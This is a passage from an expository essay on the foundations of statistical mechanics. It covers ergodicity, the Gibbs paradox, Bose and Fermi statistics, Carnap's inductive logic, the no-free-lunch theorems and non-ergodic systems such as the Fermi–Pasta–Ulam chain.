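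These objections seem decisive against equating readings with infinite-time averages. They do not affect the proof that only one stationary density exists, because it does not involve measurement.

### Exceptions of zero volume

Birkhoff's theorem allows exceptions, provided that together they have zero volume. A set of zero volume can still contain possible microstates. The molecules could, for example, bounce straight back and forth between two walls, although the microstates in which they do so have zero volume. Badino points out that the energy surface itself has zero volume in the full phase space, and the theory places every isolated gas on such a surface. Sets of zero volume can also be large in other respects. The fractions between 0 and 1 have a total length of zero, yet every interval in that range, however short, contains infinitely many of them.

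To dismiss the exceptions, we have to assume that a set of zero volume has zero probability. This assumption is part of what the ergodic argument was supposed to show, since its purpose was to explain why phase volume measures probability.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers two replies. First, physicists ignore sets of zero volume in many other areas, so perhaps critics should have to show that these exceptions matter. Second, the success of statistical mechanics suggests that the exceptional microstates are rare. The second reply is reasonable, but it is essentially Tolman's justification, and someone who accepts it hardly needs the theorem.

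### Malament and Zabell's continuity condition

In 1980 the philosopher David Malament and Sandy Zabell proposed an explanation that does not use infinite-time averages. As van Lith explains, they distinguish the actual probability of finding a gas in a region from the region's volume, and ask under what conditions the two agree.

Malament and Zabell assume that the actual probabilities are stationary in equilibrium and translation-continuous, meaning that shifting a region very slightly in phase space changes its probability very slightly. Suppose all the probability lay on a single line drawn across a square. Shifting the line sideways by any distance, however small, would reduce its probability from 1 to 0, so this distribution is not translation-continuous. Malament and Zabell proved that translation continuity is equivalent to giving zero probability to every set of zero volume. The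 actual distribution therefore has a density, and for an ergodic system the only stationary density is the uniform one.

They combined this with results showing that, for large numbers of particles under the uniform distribution, a quantity such as pressure is very probably close to its phase average. A reading at a single moment should therefore be close to that average, without the gas having to pass through its microstates first.

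Translation continuity is a weak assumption, much like Poincaré's limit on how steeply the probabilities of a roulette wheel's rotations can vary. Nobody can prepare a gas with infinite precision, and small outside disturbances would blur any distribution concentrated on a line. Badino objects that we can still construct sets of zero volume to which we would be reluctant to give zero probability. Still, the condition is much weaker than requiring equal weights, because every probability density satisfies it, however uneven.

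The requirement of stationarity is harder to defend. Van Lith reports Stephen Leeds's 1989 objection that a gas which has recently spread out cannot have an exactly stationary distribution. A uniform distribution stays uniform when we follow the motion backwards, so if the probabilities for a gas are exactly uniform now, they must have been exactly uniform an hour ago. But they were not uniform then if someone had confined the gas to the left half of the box. Van Lith notes that the difficulty mainly concerns objective probabilities, since people can change their degrees of belief for reasons other than the motion.

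Van Lith suggests requiring only that the expected values of the relevant quantities stay within narrow limits. A distribution that doesn't meet this condition at first can come to meet it, but the uniqueness proof no longer applies. Ergodicity also doesn't ensure that a gas will come to meet it. A thousand pointers that start close together and all take steps of √2 − 1 will stay close together forever, although each is ergodic. They can spread out only if the motion has a stronger property called mixing, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares to stirring whisky into water until every part of the glass contains the same proportion.

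### Vranas's nearly ergodic systems

Many systems to which physicists apply statistical mechanics are probably not ergodic, and Malament and Zabell's argument does not cover non-ergodic systems. In 1998 the philosopher Peter Vranas extended the argument to what he called epsilon-ergodic systems, which are ergodic except in a region that takes up a small fraction ε of the volume. He replaced the continuity condition with the condition that regions of very small volume have very small probability, and proved that every stationary distribution that satisfies this condition on such a system is very close to the uniform one.

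For example, suppose the exceptional region has a volume share of 0.001 and a probability of 0.01. A stationary density must be uniform over the rest of the accessible phase space, so the probability of any region differs from its volume share by at most 0.01. Van Lith notes that Vranas also allows the probabilities to fluctuate slightly over time, which helps with Leeds's objection. *Explaining Thermodynamic-Like Behaviour In Terms of Epsilon-Ergodicity* (2013) argues that epsilon-ergodicity explains why gases approach equilibrium, and cites evidence that the relevant gases are epsilon-ergodic.

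An error of 0.01 hardly matters when we predict that a gas will be close to evenly spread, but a guarantee that allows such errors cannot support probabilities as small as the 8 × 10⁻³¹ for the all-left arrangement of the toy gas. Vranas's continuity condition also assumes more than Malament and Zabell's translation continuity, which does not by itself make small regions improbable, because a smooth density can put 99% of the probability into 1% of the volume.

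### Does ergodicity explain the success?

The philosophers John Earman and Miklós Rédei argued in 1996 that ergodic theory does not explain why statistical mechanics works. Phase averages give correct predictions even for some systems that are not ergodic, so something else must explain their success there. We could reasonably expect the same explanation to work for ergodic systems, in which case ergodicity would add nothing to the explanation. Van Lith finds this argument convincing.

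The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the mathematician David Lavis replied by questioning whether a single property must explain the behaviour of every system. Different systems may reach equilibrium for different reasons, just as one house may be warm because of the sun and another because of a stove, so Earman and Rédei's argument is not conclusive. But ergodic and non-ergodic gases both have an enormous number of molecules, which is a good reason to look there first for a shared explanation.

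Lavis uses ergodic theory to interpret probability as a share of time, as Boltzmann did in 1868. Jan von Plato had defended a similar view but restricted it to ergodic systems, because in other systems the share can depend on the starting microstate. Lavis avoids this restriction with the ergodic decomposition theorem. As Frigg and Werndl state it in *Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2023), if the motion preserves volume and the total volume is finite, the phase space divides in exactly one way into invariant parts within which the motion is ergodic. The probability that a system is in a certain region is then the share of time that systems in the same invariant part spend there.

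For the pointer with steps of 0.4, each part is a set of five positions. The probability of finding the pointer in the first quarter of the dial is 2/5 for a quarter of the starting positions and 1/5 for the rest. The average over all starting positions is 1/4, the same as under the uniform distribution.

On this reading, the probabilities within a part are facts about the motion and do not depend on anyone's ignorance. But the motion does not determine the probability that the system is in a given part. If we weight the parts by their volume, we again need a reason to treat volume as probability.

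Van Lith rejects time-average probabilities because they cannot change as a gas approaches equilibrium. On that definition, a gas just released from the left half of a box would have the same probability of being evenly spread as one that has been settling for days. Lavis instead describes the approach to equilibrium by treating equilibrium as a matter of degree and using Boltzmann's entropy to measure how close the gas is to it at each moment.

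## Which arrangements count as different (1924–1952)

The ergodic theorem can show that a system spends equal times in equal volumes of phase space, but only given a prior choice of which microstates are distinct. If two molecules of the same gas swap places, the result could count as a new arrangement or as the old one. Giving each arrangement equal weight leads to different predictions in the two cases, and ignorance about the molecules is no help in choosing between them. Physicists had to learn the answer from experiments on light and matter.

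### Mixing two samples of gas

The problem goes back to a puzzle that Gibbs raised in the 1870s. Suppose a wall divides a box into two halves of volume V, with N molecules in each half at the same temperature and pressure. Boltzmann's entropy is k ln W, where k is a constant and W measures how many microstates are available. Removing the wall doubles the space open to each of the 2N molecules. W therefore grows by a factor of 2²ᴺ, and the entropy rises by

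k ln 2²ᴺ = 2Nk ln 2.

This is correct if the two halves hold different gases. The gases mix and do not separate again by themselves. With a membrane that lets only one of them through, the mixing could have done work, up to the temperature times the rise in entropy. For 6 × 10²³ molecules in total at room temperature, that is about 1,700 joules.

If both halves hold the same gas, removing the wall makes no measurable difference, and sliding it back restores the original state, so the entropy should not rise. But the calculation doesn't depend on the kind of molecule, so it still gives an increase of 2Nk ln 2, a contradiction known as the Gibbs paradox.

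Gibbs proposed a solution in the last chapter of his 1902 book. As Saunders (2020), in *The Concept 'Indistinguishable'*, explains, Gibbs treated microstates as identical if they differ only in which of several similar particles is where. There are N! ways to assign N different positions and momenta to N numbered molecules, so the count for each half falls from Vᴺ to Vᴺ/N! (leaving out the momenta, which do not affect the comparison). Removing the wall now multiplies the number of microstates by

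[(2V)²ᴺ/(2N)!] ÷ [Vᴺ/N!]² = 2²ᴺ(N!)²/(2N)!,

which is close to √(πN). For the same 6 × 10²³ molecules, the entropy rises by about 28k instead of 4 × 10²³k. The tiny remainder is real, because the wall kept exactly N molecules on each side and without it the numbers can fluctuate.

Textbooks usually justify dividing by N! with quantum mechanics, in which swapping two identical particles leaves the state unchanged. *Statistical mechanics from quantum envariance and exchange symmetry* (2025) does the same. Saunders (2013), in *Indistinguishability*, points out that this justification does not cover particles that differ from one another, such as complex fatty molecules suspended in a liquid. No two droplets of fat in a glass of milk are exactly alike, yet we would not expect a large entropy of mixing from pouring two glasses of the same milk together.

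### A classical answer from equal probability

Zhang (2026), in *Classical Resolution of the Gibbs Paradox from the Equal Probability Principle*, keeps every molecule distinct and does not divide by N!. If both halves hold the same gas, nobody knows which N of the 2N molecules are on the left. There are (2N)!/(N!)² ways to divide them, and Zhang gives them all equal probability. This uncertainty already adds about 2Nk ln 2 to the entropy while the wall is in place, so removing the wall leaves the entropy almost unchanged. With two different gases, we know which molecules are on which side, so the entropy starts lower and rises by the full 2Nk ln 2 when the wall is removed.

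In the toy gas of 100 molecules, there are 1.01 × 10²⁹ possible arrangements with a wall in place and 50 molecules on each side, and 1.27 × 10³⁰ without the wall. Removing the wall therefore raises the entropy by 2.5k. For someone who knew which 50 molecules were on the left, it would rise by 69k. Gibbs's method also gives 2.5k, because Zhang's count is (2N)! times as large as Gibbs's both with and without the wall.

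A drawback of Zhang's solution is that the total entropy of two separate boxes is no longer the sum of their individual entropies. Saunders doubts that any general statement of the second law is possible without such sums. The equal weights also need a different justification here, because no molecule can cross the wall while it is in place, so the molecules' motion cannot make the different divisions equally probable. Zhang justifies the weights by our having no preference among the divisions. A better reason would be that someone slid the wall into a gas that was already well mixed.

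Zhang's view is that a person who knew where each molecule started could extract work even from two samples of the same gas, using a membrane that responds to the molecules' distinguishing features. That makes sense for droplets of fat, but two helium atoms in their lowest energy state have no such features, so no membrane could sort them by their original side after mixing.

In the standard account, the mixing entropy also jumps from 2Nk ln 2 for gases that differ even slightly to zero for identical ones. *Resolving the Gibbs Paradox through Local Free Space and Collision Potential* (2026) avoids the jump by making the mixing entropy depend on how the molecules collide, so that it shrinks to zero as the gases become alike. But the jump may not need a remedy. Saunders cites the physicist Nico van Kampen, who argued that a chemist makes no practical mistake by ignoring a difference that nobody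 can use to do work. Most substances are mixtures of isotopes, for example, but chemists usually treat them as uniform.

### Two particles in two states

Suppose two particles can each be in state L or state R. If we number the particles, there are four cases (LL, LR, RL and RR). The Indian physicist Satyendra Nath Bose counted only how many particles are in each state, which leaves three cases. The Italian physicist Enrico Fermi also ruled out two particles sharing a state, which leaves one. If the cases in each count are equally probable, the probability that both particles are in L is 1/4 when the particles are numbered, 1/3 in Bose's count and 0 in Fermi's.

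| Counting | Equally probable cases | Both in L | One in each | Both in R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered particles | 4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Bose | 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Fermi | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

For N particles and C states, numbering the particles gives Cᴺ cases. For Bose's counting, we can draw each case as a row of N crosses, one for each particle, with C − 1 strokes to separate the states. The row "××|×", for example, puts two particles in the first state and one in the second. The number of different rows is

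(N + C − 1)!/[N!(C − 1)!].

For Fermi's counting, we choose which N of the C states hold a particle, which can be done in C!/[N!(C − N)!] ways.

Bose's probabilities require more than treating the particles as interchangeable, because Gibbs did that too and his method gives the same 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 as numbered particles. If we plot the position of one particle against that of the other, the possibilities fill a square. Treating swapped arrangements as identical folds the square along its diagonal. If we divide the container into two halves, the two quarters of the square with one particle in each half overlap to form one full quarter. The quarters with both particles in the same half each fold into a triangle of half that area. One particle in each half is therefore still twice as probable as both on the left.

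Saunders's *On the Explanation for Quantum Statistics* attributes the difference to how the two theories measure size. Classical mechanics uses continuous volumes, which folding can halve. Quantum mechanics uses discrete states, and a state with both particles in L counts as one whole state, just like a state with one particle in each.

Bose's 1/3 applies only if L and R are single quantum states, but each half of a real container has an enormous number of states. If each half has 10 states, the probability that both particles are on the left is 0.262 under Bose's counting and 0.237 under Fermi's. With 1,000 states in each half, the probabilities are 0.2501 and 0.2499. In air at room temperature, the available states outnumber the molecules by millions to one. All three methods then agree almost exactly about how the molecules spread out, so the earlier calculations for the toy gas still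 hold.

### What light, atoms and electrons showed

The methods give different results when there are about as many particles as states, or more. Physicists first met such a case in the radiation from hot bodies. In 1900 the German physicist Max Planck assumed that the energy at each frequency ν comes in equal units of hν, where h is a constant. He then had to count the ways of sharing N units among C oscillators. To match the measured spectrum, he used the formula that later became Bose's.

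Einstein proposed in 1905 that light consists of particles, now called photons. If they are independent, we should number them, and the average number per state is e⁻ˣ, where x = hν/kT and T is the temperature. Planck's counting gives 1/(eˣ − 1), which agrees with measurements. The two results are close at high frequencies, differing by less than 1% at x = 5, but at x = 0.1 numbering the photons gives 0.90 per state and Planck's counting gives 9.5.

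In 1924 Bose sent Einstein a paper that derived Planck's law by treating photons as particles with positions and momenta. He divided the phase space of a single photon into cells of volume h³ and counted how many photons were in each cell. Boltzmann had been free to choose the size of his cells, but the size of Bose's was fixed by the measured value of h.

Einstein translated the paper into German, had it published and applied the same method to atoms. In December 1924 he noted that the method does not treat molecules as statistically independent, even if they exert no forces on one another. The method also predicted that in a cold enough gas a large share of the atoms would collect in the lowest-energy state, forming a condensate. Experimenters first produced one in a dilute gas in 1995.

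Electrons follow Fermi's counting instead. If the free electrons in a metal behaved like classical gas molecules, they would absorb a large amount of heat as the metal warmed. In copper at room temperature they absorb less than 2% of that amount, because most of the nearby states are already full. *The Quantum Nature of Identity in Human Thought* (2014) states the general rule that the counting depends on spin, a built-in angular momentum that comes in whole or half units. Particles with whole-number spin, such as photons, follow Bose's counting, and those with half-integer spin, such as electrons, follow Fermi's.

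Someone who knew only that there were two particles and two states could not have worked this out. All three methods assign equal probability to each case in a complete list, and each list looks reasonable. Equal weights gave correct predictions only after experiments had shown which list to use for which particles.

### Carnap's two ways to spread belief

The German-born philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced a similar choice when he tried to build a logic that would determine how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. He presented this logic in a 1945 paper and developed it in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). Suppose we draw three balls from an urn, each black or white, and the first two are black. To find the probability that the third is also black, we can start by giving equal weight either to each possible sequence of three colors or to each possible number of black balls. In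 the second case, we divide each number's weight equally among the sequences with that many black balls.

| Black balls | Sequences | Weight of each sequence, if sequences are equal | Weight of each sequence, if totals are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | BBB | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 2 | BBW, BWB, WBB | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 1 | BWW, WBW, WWB | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 0 | WWW | 1/8 | 1/4 |

After two black balls, only BBB and BBW remain possible. If all sequences are equally probable, the probability of a third black ball is 1/8 ÷ (1/8 + 1/8), or 1/2. If all totals are equally probable, it is 1/4 ÷ (1/4 + 1/12), or 3/4.

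If every arrangement gets equal weight, the colors of earlier balls don't change the probability that the next one is black, as Boole had noticed a century earlier. In *On Inductive Logic*, Carnap gives the example of a hundred black balls in a row, after which that probability is still 1/2. If each possible total of black balls gets equal weight instead, the probability is 101/102, as Laplace's rule of succession gives.

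Carnap (1955), in *Statistical and Inductive Probability*, found that several philosophers had recommended giving every sequence equal weight, including Charles Sanders Peirce, Ludwig Wittgenstein and, in one chapter of his book, Keynes. He thought they had chosen the wrong method because they had not asked whether it allowed people to learn from experience.

Giving equal weight to totals is the same as Bose's counting, with particles in place of draws and states in place of colours. With two draws, the totals of two, one and no black balls each have probability 1/3. For N draws and k colours, Carnap's paper gives (N + k − 1)!/[N!(k − 1)!] possible sets of colour counts, the same formula as Bose's for N particles in k states. Both methods make repetition more likely. If the first ball is black, the second is black with probability 2/3 instead of 1/2, and photons likewise gather in the same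 state more often than independent particles would.

The match is only mathematical. Measurements of radiation show that photons gather in this way, whereas Carnap wanted to know what to expect from an urn before making any observations.

### What could justify equal weight on totals?

Carnap thought there were compelling reasons to give the same weight to sequences that differ only in order, because the evidence does not distinguish one unobserved ball from another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, the British philosopher W. E. Johnson had introduced this requirement in 1924, and Carnap had read the passage but forgotten it. Both methods satisfy the requirement, so it cannot help us choose between them.

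Carnap also did not think that the principle of indifference could justify equal weight on totals, since the totals obviously differ in how many sequences produce them. Only one sequence gives three black balls, but three sequences give two black balls. He concluded in 1945 that only the method's consequences could justify it. He cared most about the consequence that, other things being equal, people should expect an event more strongly the more often similar events have happened. If the first three draws are black, white and black, equal weight on totals gives a probability of 3/5 that the fourth is black, while equal weight on sequences still gives 1/2.

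Many other methods also allow learning. In *The Continuum of Inductive Methods* (1952), Carnap described a whole family of them. After s black balls in n draws from an urn with k possible colours, they put the probability of another black ball at

(s + λ/k)/(n + λ),

where λ determines how slowly people learn. With two colours and two black balls in two draws, λ = 2 gives 3/4, the same as equal weight on totals. But λ = 20 gives 0.55, and as λ grows without limit the answer returns to 1/2. At that time Carnap compared choosing a method to choosing a saw or a car, which people replace if it serves them badly. He later preferred to base the choice on more general principles.

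His appeal to learning is persuasive, but it does not show that equal weight on totals follows from ignorance. For 100 draws, this method makes the all-black sequence about 10²⁹ times as probable as any particular sequence with 50 black balls, so it strongly favours a uniform world before any ball is drawn. If the colours were the results of independent tosses of a fair coin, equal weight on sequences would predict better. Carnap accepted that, for any two methods, the first does better than the second in some possible worlds.

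The weights also depend on how we describe the colours. Suppose every ball is blue or white, and we want the probability that four balls are all white. Equal weight on sequences gives 1/16, and equal weight on totals gives 1/5. If we distinguish dark blue from light blue, the answers fall to 1/81 and 1/15. Carnap avoided the contradiction by always using the finest division that people can make, or want to make, in a given investigation, so the answer depends on what the investigators choose to distinguish. Bose had no such choice, because h fixes the number of states.

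### No free lunch

Carnap's objection to equal weight on sequences applies well beyond urns. In the 1990s the American researcher David Wolpert and others proved "no free lunch" theorems about machine learning, in which a program uses examples to make predictions about new cases. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove a simple version by counting. Suppose an unknown function assigns one of k values to each of n inputs, and we have seen its values for m of them. Then kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit what we have seen. For any unseen input, kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of these functions give each possible value. If all functions were equally probable at the start, each value for the unseen input has probability 1/k, whatever the data.

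In their example, the inputs and outputs run from 0 to 18, and the function has given 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Most people would guess that it always returns its input, and so gives 0 for 0. But x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fits equally well if we keep only the remainder after dividing by 19, and it gives 9 for 0. About 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, and they are divided equally among the 19 possible outputs for 0.

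This generalizes Carnap's result. A sequence of draws is a function that assigns a colour to each draw, so giving equal weight to all functions is the same as giving equal weight to all sequences.

The theorem concerns only inputs that the program has not seen, since a program could score perfectly on seen inputs by memorizing them. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains that including the seen inputs could give misleading results. The theorem also requires equal weights. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) states a version in which all methods have the same average error over all possible probability distributions, and points out that this average treats every distribution as equally likely. We don't have to weight them equally. Almost all possible functions are patternless lists of values, so someone who weights all functions equally is nearly certain from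 the start that there is no simple pattern to find.

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same argument applies to learning from experience which functions are more likely. If every possible series of problems is equally probable, we can infer nothing about the next problem from the ones we have already solved. They illustrate this with creatures that each have a fixed function for responding to their surroundings and die if they respond wrongly. If all functions are equally common at first, the creatures that survive three days of tests do no better than chance on the fourth. Natural selection can favour good predictors only if some functions are more common than others in the initial population.

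Ebtekar and colleagues propose giving more weight to functions that a short computer program can produce. They admit that a program's length depends on the programming language, and that almost any preference can look like a preference for simplicity in a suitable language. They therefore measure length relative to the information a learner already has. This is a reasonable way to choose unequal weights, but it abandons the idea that a person with no information should treat all functions alike.

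The same problem affects Tolman's view that experiments justify the equal-probability postulate. Physicists can give equal weight to every microstate of a gas and still learn from experiments, but only if they don't also give equal weight to every possible series of results. If they did, a thousand correct predictions of pressure would give them no reason to trust the next one.

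## Large systems that are not ergodic (1949–2026)

By the 1930s most physicists thought the question of ergodicity was settled. In 1923 Enrico Fermi had extended a theorem of Poincaré's and conjectured that even a slight disturbance makes almost any integrable system ergodic. Thirty years later Fermi took part in a computer simulation that cast doubt on the conjecture, and mathematicians have since proved that many slightly disturbed systems are not ergodic. Predictions based on equal weights still often succeed for such systems.

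### A chain that nearly returned to its start

A system is integrable if it has as many independent conserved quantities as degrees of freedom. A chain of N particles moving along a line has N degrees of freedom. If N is greater than 1, an integrable chain cannot be ergodic, because it has conserved quantities besides the energy.

A row of particles joined by ideal springs is integrable. It has as many patterns of vibration, called modes, as it has moving particles, and it can vibrate in several at once. The energy in each mode stays constant, so a row that starts in only one mode stays in that mode.

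Fermi, Pasta and Ulam (1955), in *Studies of Nonlinear Problems. I*, simulated a row with slightly imperfect springs on the MANIAC I computer at Los Alamos, using a program by Mary Tsingou. If xᵢ is the displacement of particle i, one version of their equation of motion was

ẍᵢ = (xᵢ₊₁ + xᵢ₋₁ − 2xᵢ) + α[(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ)² − (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁)²].

The first term is the force from ideal springs. The second is an extra force, at most about a tenth as large, that lets the modes exchange energy. Fermi and his colleagues wanted to measure how quickly the energy would spread. Equal weights over the energy surface imply that each of 32 modes should end up with about 3% of the energy on average.

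In the best-known run, the chain had 32 particles and fixed ends, and α was 1/4. It started at rest in the shape of a single sine wave, so all the energy was in the lowest mode. Energy flowed into the second mode and then the third, as expected. After that it moved back and forth among only the first few modes, and at one point the second mode had more energy than all the others together. Towards the end of about 30,000 time steps, nearly all the energy was back in the lowest mode. Fermi and colleagues put that mode's energy within 1% of its starting value, while a later history, *The Fermi-Pasta-Ulam "numerical experiment"*, puts the shortfall at 3% after 157 periods of the mode. Fermi and colleagues found "very little, if any, tendency toward equipartition".

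### Kolmogorov, Arnold and Moser

In 1954 the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published a theorem that helps explain this behaviour, although Fermi's group almost certainly did not know of it. Vladimir Arnold and Jürgen Moser later completed the proof, and mathematicians call the result the KAM theorem after all three.

The theorem starts from the geometry of integrable systems. A single mode moves around a closed curve in its own phase space. Two modes move on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, and 32 modes move on a 32-dimensional torus. The energy surface of that chain has 63 dimensions, so each torus has zero volume within it, and different starting states generally lie on different tori.

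Now suppose we disturb the system slightly. If two frequencies are in a simple ratio such as 2 to 1, the disturbance can push repeatedly in the same direction, like someone pushing a swing in time with its motion, and destroy the torus. If the frequencies are far enough from all such ratios, the pushes largely cancel out and the torus survives, slightly deformed. According to the KAM theorem, most tori survive if the disturbance is weak enough and the frequencies vary suitably from one torus to another.

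The destroyed tori leave gaps throughout phase space, which is why Poincaré could prove that a typical disturbance leaves no smooth conserved quantity except energy. Fermi took the absence of such quantities as a sign of ergodicity, but a system that starts on a surviving torus stays on it forever. Together the surviving tori have positive volume, so we cannot dismiss them as exceptions with zero volume. We can divide them into two invariant sets that each have positive volume, which means the system is not ergodic.

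*The Fermi-Pasta-Ulam-Tsingou problem after 70 years* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the mathematician Bob Rink proved that almost all motions of such chains with fixed ends are of this regular kind if the energy is low enough. How low the energy must be depends on the number of particles, and a crystal has far more than 32.

### What happens in longer chains

Bambusi, Carati and Maiocchi (2026), in *A survey on rigorous results for the dynamics of periodic FPU chains*, compare Fermi's chain with the Toda chain, which has springs whose force varies exponentially with their length. The Toda chain is integrable and resembles Fermi's chain more closely than the row of ideal springs does. A theorem by Nikolai Nekhoroshev guarantees that the Toda chain's conserved quantities change very little in Fermi's chain for a time of at least

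exp[(ε*/ε)^(1/(2N − 2))],

where ε measures the size of the starting vibration and ε* is a threshold below which the theorem applies. If ε is a hundredth of ε*, the guarantee lasts about 22,000 units of time for two particles but only 3 units for 32. The best known threshold also shrinks more than exponentially as particles are added. Bambusi and colleagues conclude that no rigorous result yet explains the simulation in the limit that matters most to physics, where the total energy grows in proportion to the number of particles.

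Simulations suggest that large chains eventually share their energy equally. *The role of integrability in Fermi-Pasta-Ulam-Tsingou-like models* (2025) describes two stages, in which the measurable quantities first seem frozen and then drift, over much longer times, to the values that statistical mechanics predicts. Fu and colleagues find that in many large lattices the time needed is proportional to 1/g², where g measures how far the system is from a suitable integrable one, so making g ten times smaller makes the wait 100 times longer.

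This rule applies when some of the modes extend through the whole lattice. If every mode is confined to a small part of it, the time to reach equilibrium can grow as 1/g⁴ or even 1/g⁶. With 1/g⁶, a tenfold reduction in g makes the time a million times longer. It is not known whether such a lattice would never reach equilibrium if g were small enough. Equal weights thus seem to give the right equilibrium result for many large lattices, but not the time needed to reach equilibrium.

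### Hard balls

The KAM theorem requires smooth forces, so it does not apply to hard balls, which exert no force until they touch. Their collisions also make them good candidates for ergodicity. If two balls approach a third along nearly the same line, its round surface sends them off in noticeably different directions, and later collisions magnify the difference.

Yakov Sinai proved in 1970 that two hard discs are ergodic in a flat box where a disc that leaves through one side re-enters through the opposite side. We can describe the motion of two discs or balls as a point bouncing off a round obstacle. With more of them, the obstacles are cylinders in a space of more dimensions. A cylinder is straight along its length, so a bounce does not magnify every difference between two paths. Mathematicians had to show that a long series of collisions magnifies almost all of the differences that a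 single bounce does not.

The proof for three balls came in 1991, and the general proof in about 2010. *Singularities and nonhyperbolic manifolds do not coincide* (Simányi 2012) supplies the last missing step in a proof for any number of identical balls in two or more dimensions. The proof requires that the total energy is fixed, the total momentum is zero, and the balls are small enough to get from any arrangement to any other.

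For this model, Boltzmann's conclusion that a gas spends equal times in equal volumes of phase space is a theorem. But real molecules attract and repel one another gradually, and Simányi's result, like Birkhoff's theorem, sets no limit on the time needed. It also holds for two balls as well as for 10²⁰, although two balls do not exert a steady pressure. Ergodicity alone is therefore not enough for the predictions.

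### Khinchin's large numbers

The Soviet mathematician Aleksandr Khinchin, whose book on the foundations of statistical mechanics appeared in English in 1949, made the number of particles the centre of his explanation. He considered only quantities that are sums over the particles,

f = f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N,

where each term depends on the position and momentum of one particle. The total kinetic energy is one example, and the number of molecules on the left of a box is another. He also assumed that the total energy is such a sum, which leaves out forces between particles.

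Let ⟨f⟩ be the phase average of f, and f̄ its average over infinite time from a given starting microstate. Lucente, Baldovin and colleagues (2026), in *Khinchin's ergodicity and typicality in statistical mechanics*, state his result as

Prob(|f̄ − ⟨f⟩|/|⟨f⟩| ≥ c₁N^(−1/4)) ≤ c₂N^(−1/4),

where c₁ and c₂ are constants not far from 1. For N = 10²⁰, N^(−1/4) is 10⁻⁵. If both constants equal 1, the probability that the time average differs from the phase average by one part in 100,000 or more is at most 1 in 100,000.

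The number of molecules on the left illustrates where the exponent comes from. Under equal weights, its typical relative departure from N/2 is about N^(−1/2), or 10⁻¹⁰ for N = 10²⁰. Motion preserves the uniform distribution, so the expected departure is the same at every moment, and averaging over time cannot increase it. A non-negative quantity with an average of 10⁻¹⁰ has a probability of at most 10⁻¹⁰/10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁵ of reaching 10⁻⁵. In general, the probability that the time-averaged departure reaches N^(−1/4) is at most about N^(−1/2)/N^(−1/4) = N^(−1/4).

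This argument does not require that the path cover the energy surface, or even that the molecules collide. In 1963, Mazur and van der Linden extended the theorem to particles with short-range forces between them.

However, Khinchin's theorem itself uses equal weights to calculate probability. He proved that the exceptional starting states take up a small share of the volume. To conclude that we will rarely meet them in a laboratory, we have to assume that a small volume has a small probability. The ergodic theorem needed this assumption only for sets of zero volume, so Khinchin's argument assumes more about probability, though it assumes less about motion.

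The weights do not have to be equal. If the true probability density is nowhere more than 1,000 times the uniform one, the bound for 10²⁰ particles rises from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻², which is still small. But if someone has just confined the gas to the left half of its box, the density there is 2ᴺ times the uniform one. The bound is then useless, so Khinchin's theorem does not explain why such a gas spreads out.

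Khinchin's theorem also leaves out many quantities, including some that interest physicists, as *Role of chaos for the validity of statistical mechanics laws* (2008) points out. The energy of a mode in Fermi's chain, for example, depends on products of the momenta of different particles, so it is not the kind of sum the theorem covers. The return of the energy to the lowest mode is therefore compatible with the theorem.

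### Tests on integrable chains

Lucente and colleagues tested Khinchin's idea on systems known not to be ergodic. One was a chain of 1,000 particles joined by ideal springs. They gave equal amplitudes to some of the lowest modes and no energy to the others, then tracked the momentum of particle 123. Over a long time, the distribution of this momentum approached Maxwell's law, as equal weights predict. The time this takes grows in proportion to the length of the chain.

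The momentum of one particle is a sum of contributions from all the excited modes, which vibrate at different frequencies. If there are enough modes, this sum behaves over time much like a sum of independent random numbers. The energies of the modes never change, so they stay as unequal as they were at the start.

Lucente and colleagues also replaced the modes with random mixtures of them, and in 30 different choices of mixtures the energy became almost evenly shared among them. The energy's long-run value matches the equal-weight prediction if the starting states come from the microcanonical distribution, and also for certain starting states in which only some modes have energy. For other starting distributions, the time averages and the equal-weight averages differ permanently.

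They then gave the springs random stiffnesses, which confines many of the modes to short stretches of the chain. Starting from 100,000 different states, they calculated the long-run energy of a quarter of the chain. As the chain got longer, this energy varied less relative to its size, in agreement with Khinchin. A quantity that depends on only a few confined modes need not behave this way, because it does not combine enough independent contributions.

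The other main test used a Toda chain of 256 particles, which all started at their resting positions with momenta drawn from Maxwell's law. In a stretch of 16 particles, the long-run averages of kinetic and potential energy matched the standard predictions over a wide range of temperatures, although each average came from a single simulation. The chain's conserved quantities stayed constant to within 0.1%, so rounding errors did not produce the agreement by making the simulated chain ergodic.

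The predictions failed for the specific heat (the energy needed to raise the temperature by one degree), which depended strongly on the starting state. At very low energies, the modes also do not share energy equally, as in Fermi's simulation.

Lucente and colleagues conclude that statistical mechanics works because systems are large and physicists measure suitable quantities, and that the details of the motion matter much less. Their results are good evidence that ergodicity is unnecessary for some important averages. But the momenta in the Toda test followed Maxwell's law from the start, which made agreement easier, and specific heat is one of the most basic quantities experimenters measure. The choice of starting states still affects the results.

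### A formulation without ergodicity

Cedeño-Pérez and López-Velázquez (2026), in *Invariant Measures in Hamiltonian Systems*, argue that classical statistical mechanics does not need ergodicity. They respond to Barry Simon's 1984 list of problems in mathematical physics. Simon had argued that the theory rests on the ergodic hypothesis, which the KAM theorem shows to be false for many systems, and he asked for proofs of ergodicity for particular ones.

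Cedeño-Pérez and López-Velázquez instead construct the microcanonical distribution directly. They measure the area of a region A on the energy surface and divide each small piece of area by |∇H|, the rate at which the energy changes as we move away from the surface:

ω(A) = (1/Ω) ∫_A dμ/|∇H|,

where μ is ordinary area and Ω makes the total probability 1. The division has a simple meaning. By Hamilton's equations, |∇H| is also the speed at which the microstate moves through phase space, so a region gets more weight where the microstate moves slowly.

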